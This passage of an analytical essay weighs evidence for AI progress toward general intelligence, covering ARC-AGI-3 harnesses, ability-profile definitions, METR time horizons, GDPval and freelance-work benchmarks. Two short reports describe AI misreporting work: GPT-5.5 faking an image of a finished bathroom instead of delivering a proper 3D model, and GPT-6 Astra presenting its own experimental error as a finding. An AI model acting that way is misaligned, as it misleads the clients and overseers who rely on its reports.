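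Other teams went further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write a program that simulated each game, test it against what had happened, and use it to plan their moves. Their best score came from Claude models that they did not retrain. NVIDIA (2026) connected the games to an agent system it had built to speed up chip software, and raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Both results are for the public games only, and Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model to rerun the games that had gone badly, then kept the better score.

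These harnesses differ in how much they contribute. Telling a model to build a program of the game and test it gives the model a good method that a person thought of. NVIDIA's system supplies memory, tools and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls, none of it specific to the games. The provider adapter supplies only storage, which lets the model keep its reasoning between moves. If a person who forgot their reasoning after each move, and had only their notes to go on, played much better once cured, people would credit the person's ability and not the cure.

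The details of Astra's scores support this reading. ARC Prize tested it at several levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98% and 100% at every level from medium up. Astra could probably solve the games easily, but spent much of its effort in the standard setup working out again what it had already worked out.

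The software also can't fully explain the rise in scores, because similar settings did much less for the previous model. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, and tripling that gives only 40%. The main change between July and September was the model. Astra even did part of the harness's job by writing itself rules that resembled the programs Zeng and colleagues had instructed their models to write. ARC Prize had predicted in its own paper that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as happened earlier with step-by-step reasoning.

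For most purposes, the adapter score is the better guide to what these systems can do, while the standard score is better for comparing companies on equal terms. The gap between the two is still informative, because a system that needs its complete working preserved has not condensed what it learned, as people do when they finish a game knowing how it works. The gap was 37 points for Astra in September and 30 for its successor in December, while Gemini 4 Argon's was 48.

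### What follows when the gap closes?

ARC Prize says that its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It argues that there is no AGI while such a gap remains. In the spring it released its data on human players, which it presented as proof that we "do not yet have AGI."

If an AGI could learn anything a person can, then a fair test that people pass and machines fail shows that the machines aren't AGI. But if the machines pass, that shows only that this test no longer distinguishes them from people. ARC Prize hasn't announced AGI since machines beat the games. It is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027, which Faisal describes as aimed at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. The claim that "there is still a residual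 gap" will therefore be true for as long as anyone can design a test that machines fail, even if those tests cover less and less of what people do.

Before Astra, a commenter at The Algorithmic Bridge said that a score of 100% would be irrelevant because companies always win by training on large collections of similar games. OpenAI may have done so, but the commenter offered no evidence that it had, and ARC Prize designed the private games to make that strategy hard. It rejected pairs of games if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. If any success proves that the training data was too similar, the claim that LLMs can't handle novelty is impossible to test.

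This counts against some versions of the dead-end view more than others. The version Chollet defended in 2024, that LLMs fill in the gaps between training examples and fail far from them, now looks wrong or at least badly out of date. It barely affects LeCun's version, because ARC Prize wanted to test reasoning rather than perception and so left out nearly everything he says LLMs lack.

Success at these games would give Deutsch even less reason to change his mind. The games hide the objective, so the player has to do some guessing and testing to find it, which is closer to his account of thinking than answering an exam question is. But a designer has still decided what counts as winning, and the player cannot choose a different aim because it seems more interesting. A test of invention would come closer to what he asks for, and a high score on ARC-AGI-4 would count against the claim that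 machines only recombine what they know.

Test scores strongly support the gradual-progress claim that AI abilities have grown, on new questions as well as old ones, and at a rate that surprised the people who build the tests. They reveal very little about how far AI still is from general intelligence. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in March to 100% in December, but nobody on any side of the debate thinks AI went all the way to general intelligence in those nine months.

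The arrival view gains the most from Astra's result, which counters the objection that LLMs learn slowly, at least for learning that happens after training and in small worlds with exact rules. But Chen and colleagues' definition covers far more than this kind of learning, and ARC Prize deliberately left language, factual knowledge and culture out of its games.

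## Does a wider range of abilities show progress?

ARC Prize's games leave out most of what people use their minds for, so a high score on them can't show how wide a system's range of abilities is. The most ambitious measure of that range is a formula that covers every environment a computer could simulate. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter based it on their 2007 definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

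### Every possible environment

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent *π*. The sum runs over a set *E* of environments *μ*, which contains every computable environment whose total reward is at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*, so it lies between 0 and 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates *μ*, and the weight 2^(−*K*) halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. Each environment adds at most its weight to the score, so an agent normally needs to do well in many of them to score highly.

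Nobody can calculate Υ, for much the same reason that nobody can calculate Chollet's measure. To be sure that you had found the shortest program for an environment, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs stop.

The formula also needs a reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose chess against a certain opponent takes 1,000 bits to simulate on one machine. Chess then has a weight of 2^(−1000) and hardly affects anyone's score. But an engineer could design a machine with chess built in, so that a single bit starts a game. On that machine, chess has a weight of one half, and a program that always wins at chess but can do nothing else scores at least 0.5 out of a maximum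 of 1. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest score available. A machine with a very simple set of instructions seems a fairer choice, but the formula includes no way to decide which machines are simple.

Researchers have built approximate versions. Legg and Joel Veness made a prototype in 2011 that uses random short programs as environments, and the AGI Society lists a test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that generates interactive environments for agents of different speeds and levels. These tests can compare simple learning programs, but they are a poor guide to whether LLMs are getting closer to general intelligence, because most short programs produce very dull environments that contain nothing like a conversation or a tax form.

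### Ten domains, ten points each

Most later proposals use human abilities as the reference instead. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's many signatories include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test results rise and fall together. Most modern IQ tests are based on this theory. Each of ten domains is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

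| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that a closed can of crisps has gone mouldy | 0 | 7 |
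| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the novel draft a user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text quickly; react to a signal | 3 | 3 |
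| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

This comes much closer to supporting the gradual-progress view than anything in the previous section, because the scale's end point represents general intelligence. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, so by this measure AI covered 30% of the scale in about two years.

Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 12 came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 couldn't do as Hendrycks and colleagues tested it. Ten of those points were for visual and auditory processing, and two were for the parts of working memory that involve pictures and sounds. These abilities let a system do more, but Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, would have lost all 20 points for vision and hearing, and she was plainly a general intelligence. So the total is a reasonable measure of how much of an educated adult's range a system covers, but a less reasonable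 measure of whether it has general intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues didn't invent the ten domains to suit a verdict on AI, which protects the score from one kind of bias. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that they still had to make many decisions themselves, including how to adapt human tests to machines, what weight to give each domain and how to combine the results. The Hendrycks paper describes the tasks but has no fixed set of questions, and anyone can test a system by hand and publish an estimate. The lack of fixed questions makes it hard for a developer to train on the answers, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

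A test that works for people may measure something else in a machine. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) compared rankings of language models by their results on human psychological tests with rankings by their behaviour on matching tasks. The two rankings did not agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. A test's long record with people is therefore not enough to justify using it on language models. This finding concerns attitudes rather than abilities, though, so it doesn't show that the ten-domain score fails in the same way.

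### The zero for memory

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. This ability, continual learning, appears on many lists of what AI lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues compare its absence to amnesia. They accept that a model can hold a whole book or a large body of code in its working memory during a task, but they call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength covers for a weakness and makes the system look more general than it is. They think relying on working memory in this way is expensive and breaks down when a job takes weeks.

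In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort the missing points by how hard they will be to get. (Adam Khoja also co-wrote the paper.) They expect ordinary research and engineering to deliver nearly all of them, including better hearing and fewer invented facts. They think an intuitive grasp of physics will probably come this way too, although the best models at the time did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible. The exception is memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

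If they are right, the ten points for memory could take longer than the other 33 that GPT-5 was missing. The article's subtitle describes AI as "already halfway to AGI", which is true of the points, but the points don't measure how much of the work is done. Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Those forecasts rest on a judgment about each gap and could not have come from extrapolating the scores of 27 and 57.

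In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though newer models had by then improved a great deal at several things it measures. The scale stops at the level of a very proficient educated adult in each domain. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so even proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise a model's score above GPT-5's in that domain. This limit follows from the aim of measuring breadth, and it also stops a pocket calculator from earning extra credit for arithmetic, though someone who thinks superhuman mathematics matters will find it absurd.

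### Jagged profiles

A system with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage has a jagged profile, a pattern of very strong and very weak abilities. The word "jagged" caught on after a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts that AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked much the same. The experimenters called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier".

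Some of the jaggedness in the ten-domain profile may come from low scores that share a cause. GPT-5 lost points for visual processing, for the visual part of working memory and for induction, a reasoning task that requires discovering a rule. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that the low induction score is mostly due to poor visual processing. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text descriptions instead of pictures. If one weakness lowers three scores, fixing it will suddenly raise the total, and people may mistake that for three separate advances.

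Mineault (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, offers a more general explanation. Some brain functions shape behaviour without leaving clear traces in it, so models trained on records of what people do learn those functions badly. This would explain why more text did so little for certain abilities. Mineault wants developers to train on data about the process of thinking as well as its results. But reasoning is mostly hidden too, and its score rose from 0 to 7 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 after companies trained models to reason at length, without measuring anyone's brain. Models therefore seem able to learn at least some of these hidden functions through ordinary methods.

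Psychologists use "general" in a different sense, one that allows jaggedness to be measured statistically. They mean the common factor that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer looks for the same factor in AI models. A single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. For 19 models on five benchmarks, it accounted for 90%, so by this standard models' abilities are more closely correlated than people's. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure dropped from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, which suggests that models were beginning to specialize.

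The drop is based on only four models in the last period, which Krakauer says is too small a sample to confirm it. The bigger problem is that a correlation describes a group of models, not any one of them. If every model's scores doubled, the correlations would stay the same. They could also fall while every model improved at everything, if some improved much more at mathematics and others at general knowledge. Spearman's kind of generality may show whether models share a common ability, but it can rise or fall without AI getting any closer to doing what people can do.

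### One change, opposite verdicts

Adding up scores from ten domains assumes that strength in one makes up for weakness in another, which Hendrycks and colleagues don't fully accept. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired because it stored no memories. They recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

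Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single number but replaces the plain average with a family of averages. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalized mean is

*M*ₚ = ((1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ^*p*)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower *p* is, the more a weak domain pulls down the result, and when *p* is very negative, only the weakest domain matters. Fourati's measure averages *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

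A developer might replace a system that scores 50% in all ten domains with one that scores 90% in eight of them and 10% in the other two.

| Average | Old system | New system | Calculation for the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50 | 74 | (8 × 90 + 2 × 10)/10 |
| Geometric | 50 | 58 | (90⁸ × 10²)^(1/10) |
| Harmonic | 50 | 35 | 10/(8/90 + 2/10) |

Even when everyone agrees about what each system can do, the replacement is a large advance by the first average, a small one by the second and a serious step backwards by the third. The result changes from an advance to a step backwards at a *p* of about −⅓. Fourati's combined measure is about 57, a modest improvement.

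The right average depends on how the abilities combine in use. A firm that can assign each job to either the system or a person will benefit from the new version, because people can do the work in the two weak domains. For that firm, the arithmetic mean is about right, or may even understate the system's usefulness. If every job requires all ten abilities, the new system may be useless, and the harmonic mean is more appropriate. Actual work falls between these cases and varies by occupation, so a single value of *p* is unlikely to suit all of it.

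Applied to the ten-domain scores, Fourati's measure gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, compared with plain averages of 27% and 58%. (The paper uses a version of the profile with one more point for GPT-5.) Progress looks proportionally faster, but the remaining distance looks much longer. These figures depend heavily on the value substituted for zero scores, which nobody measured. A single zero would make both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. GPT-5's geometric mean is then about 16%, but it would be about 39% if the floor were 1% of full marks. No test of memory can tell a score of 0.0001% from a score of 1%.

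Fourati also argues that the 24% fits better with outside evidence, because versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. That comparison is less convincing now that Astra has scored 95% on the same puzzles, since hardly anyone would infer that it has 95% of general intelligence.

Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but he later scored 112 on an IQ test, above the population average. A strict average, in which one ability near zero brings the total near zero, would give him almost no general intelligence, which can't be right. Yet he needed care for the rest of his life, so the arithmetic mean would overstate what he could manage alone. His case is a good reason to report a profile of separate abilities instead of a total score.

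### Comparing machines with a sample of people

Google DeepMind has mostly taken that approach. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other colleagues there published *Levels of AGI*, which grades performance separately from breadth. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a Competent one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and the Expert and Virtuoso levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, and Deep Blue, a chess system, is a narrow Virtuoso. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the framework, it grades what a system can do regardless of how, and the system doesn't need to have a body or be in actual use.

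Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update still placed no system at the Competent level. To be rated at a level, a general system has to reach it on most mental tasks, so it can still fall short on some. This rule also makes the framework rather insensitive to breadth. *Defining AI Agents* reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who say the framework recognizes only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general, and propose five. With only two, a chatbot that learns to see and hear does not count as any more general.

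The framework also did not include a test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg also co-wrote, describes one. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

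To test a system, evaluators first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score.

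This avoids having to choose an average and compares systems with actual people instead of an imagined educated adult. It also changes what counts as a gap. Speed is one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, and GPT-5 lost seven points on it, but Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. For memory, they accept any method a system uses to keep track of information, provided it works. A model that kept good notes and consulted them might do well, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would probably suspect a contortion. Burnell and colleagues admit that this can go too far, since a test of historical knowledge measures a system's ability to search if the system may use the internet.

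Google has so far published profiles only of imaginary systems, because many of the tests don't exist. Its paper *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest in March 2026, with $200,000 in prizes, to create tests for the five of its ten faculties that most needed them: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These include the abilities that sceptics most often say LLMs lack.

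Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". If lagging means scoring below the human sample's median, most people can't match it either. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. They aren't independent, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, and the scores followed the usual bell curve, the proportion would be just one in eleven. Being slightly below average at attention is also very different from being unable to learn anything new. A useful standard would have to specify how severe a weakness must be before it counts, and the profiles alone don't establish that.

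### Are people general?

All these human-based measures assume that people are a good example of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution made us very good at a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that we seem general to ourselves because we can't perceive what we are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a fairly simple program can beat him, so in their view he is good at chess only by the low standards of our species. We are also poor at finding our way by echoes, as bats do. If "general" means "like us", they say, the definition is circular, and if it means "able to do anything", no system with finite resources will ever qualify.

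Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

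That answer is correct, but it proves less than they want. Generality can come in degrees, and a system that solves only a minute fraction of all possible problems may still solve far more than another system does. Carlsen loses to the chess program, but he can also learn to drive, do accounts or speak Spanish, none of which helped anyone survive on the savannah. The question was about breadth, and the chess example shows only that people lack depth by a machine's standards.

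Their appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem has a similar weakness. According to the theorem, no method of learning or searching beats any other when results are averaged over every possible problem. But that average gives equal weight to a vast number of problems with no pattern in them, where no method could help. Legg and Hutter's formula gives most of its weight to environments with short descriptions, so some agents can be more general than others without mastering everything.

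Goldfeder and colleagues are more convincing when they say that human-based definitions don't measure generality itself. A list of ten human abilities is one target among many, and an engineer who aimed at it might neglect useful things that people can't do. But the list is clear enough that we can measure how much of it a machine covers, whether or not "general" is a good name for it.

They would rather aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at any important human task and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, and they don't mind if it ends up specialized. By that standard, Astra's speed at learning unfamiliar games is strong evidence of progress. An LLM's inability to do everything an educated adult does matters little unless the missing abilities are important. People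 would still have to agree on which tasks are important, which is unlikely to be easier than agreeing on which abilities are general.

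## Does paid work done by AI show progress?

One way to decide which tasks matter is to look at what people pay for. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Some people prefer paid work to tests of the mind as a measure of progress because it avoids several arguments. Nobody has to decide what intelligence is, or how many points memory should be worth. Someone who pays for a floor plan has already decided that a good one is worth having. Paid work also combines abilities. A bookkeeper reads invoices, adds them up, remembers what a supplier charged last year and notices when something looks odd. A system that is brilliant at arithmetic but can't remember last year's charges will do the job badly, and nobody needs a formula for averaging its scores to see that. If machines come to outperform people at most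 work, that will affect jobs and incomes whether or not philosophers call the machines intelligent.

The definition is hard to apply because "most" could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and it isn't clear whether plumbing counts. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, uses a narrower definition, under which AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he concedes that this leaves out most jobs, and judges Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. OpenAI has used other definitions in its contracts. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles OpenAI published this year put less weight on AGI than its charter did.

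### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Its 228 tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, professionals typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable times and uses an expert's estimate instead. An AI system tries each task several times, and a program scores the results.

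METR fits a curve to those results:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Here *p* is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A better system has a higher *α*, and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so *t* = 2^(*α*/*β*). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data, with the range of uncertainty in brackets:

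| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

For Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Because this slope is gentle, someone who needs 80% reliability can hand over only much shorter tasks.

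METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI system can work alone. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is also an overall figure, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

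When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. By May 2026 the best models were so close to the top of the scale that METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a November update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours is 48 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon), and that the length now doubles every 3.6 months.

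The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons rose by 28–47% when it took account of people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out.

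Hours are a more familiar unit than points on Epoch AI's index, but equal multiples of task length still don't represent equal gains. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so recent growth doesn't seem to be an illusion caused by uneven difficulty.

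### Does a week of tasks mean a week of work?

METR warns against reading the horizon as a measure of how much of a job AI can do. Its tasks come with full instructions and a program that checks for success, and the people it times are like new hires who know nothing about the project. In most jobs, much of the difficulty is knowing the background, dealing with other people and judging whether the result is good.

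The November update included some work of that sort. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One would expect these results from how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check each attempt immediately, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was worth taking.

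OpenAI has published figures on the work its own researchers give to agents. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours instead of a week. The agents' success also varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model.

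In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. By his account, the benchmark trend implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

The factor of 133 is probably too high. Naam derived the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, and the ratio falls to 33 when matched models are compared. METR's tasks are also carefully written, whereas a researcher may ask an agent for something vague or impossible. But a good colleague would ask what a vague request means and say when a request is impossible. Dealing with bad instructions is part of most jobs, so unfair conditions don't account for the whole difference.

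### Would a client accept it?

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers work that a program can't easily score. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and experienced professionals based them on their own work. A typical product is a legal brief, a slide deck or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is

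(wins + ties)/comparisons.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026.

A score of 83% on GDPval is weaker evidence of AGI under the charter's definition than it sounds, even for office work, because each task comes with its files and instructions ready and the expert judges a single finished document. An accountant, for example, also has to find out which document the client needs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval to go along with real usefulness, but say that its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

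The newsletter SemiAnalysis objects instead to choosing domains by their share of GDP. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that the best models will matter most in a few fields such as chip design and biology. SemiAnalysis's own benchmark deliberately omits government and real estate. That makes sense for an investor who wants to know where the money will be, but someone who wants to know how general AI has become should want such industries included.

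The Remote Labor Index is a harder test that uses complete projects from the freelance market. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 domains, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, so the average project took a professional about 25 hours and cost about $580. Three people judge whether the AI's work falls short of, meets or exceeds the standard of the professional's work, and the majority decides. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, reports a 94.4% rate of agreement among the judges. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work meets or exceeds the professional standard.

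At launch in 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%, or six projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, from the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model.)

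Differences in project size don't appear to explain the difference between 83% and 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate on the index does not fall as the human completion time rises. A skilled person can quickly transcribe a piece of music that no model can, while some digital art that takes a person hours takes a model minutes. The idea behind time horizons, that longer tasks are harder for AI, holds within software but not across a wider range of work, so a model's ability to animate can't be inferred from a horizon of a week in programming.

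The kind of work seems to matter more. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts but still looked unprofessional up close. GPT-5.5, asked to model a bathroom in 3D, produced a crude, untextured shape, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. Many of the projects depend on seeing whether something looks right, and AI also did badly at this on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

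AI judges have the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human judges. The AI judge then estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, but human judges put it at 6.3%. A judge could catch the fake bathroom only by opening and inspecting the 3D file.

These figures also show why AI's ability and economic value can grow at very different rates. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Only about one in six attempts succeeds, so if every attempt used the full budget, each acceptable project would cost about $950. That is more than the average professional's price, and it excludes the cost of paying someone to identify the acceptable projects. At a success rate of 26%, the AI's cost per acceptable project would equal the professional's price. A steady improvement from 16% to 30% could therefore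 take AI from nearly useless to profitable for this work, without a corresponding leap in intelligence.

Other evidence suggests that improvement is broad as well as steady. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI did more than 6,000 job tasks. Performance rose gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of "crashing waves", or sudden jumps in ability on a narrow set of tasks. The study covers only tasks that an LLM could do in text, so it can't show whether AI is improving at work such as ring design. Within that limit, it is good evidence for the gradual-progress view.

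### Can AI do the jobs of people who study AI?

In October, Epoch AI tested whether six AI models could do its employees' work by giving them 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the results against the standards that Epoch AI applies to employees, and a score of 100% would have meant that it could safely hand the task over to a model.

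The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that this score doesn't necessarily mean they are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier standards first. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment and allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. This mistake would have made the conclusion worthless even if the rest of the experiment had been competent.

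In November, Epoch AI ran another round of tests on six models, including newer ones. None met its standard for employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

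The result is slightly less damning than it sounds, because Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task from the test after Fable 5.1 began to do it acceptably most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them leaves the ones that models tend to fail. The test still helps identify what Epoch AI needs people for, but a count of failed tasks understates how much AI has taken over.

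In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though this estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

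These claims are compatible with Epoch AI's results. Current models are best at writing code, and Anthropic's engineers still direct and review much of it. An employee at Epoch AI has to produce work that is acceptable as it stands, whereas an engineer at Anthropic can send Claude's draft back. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

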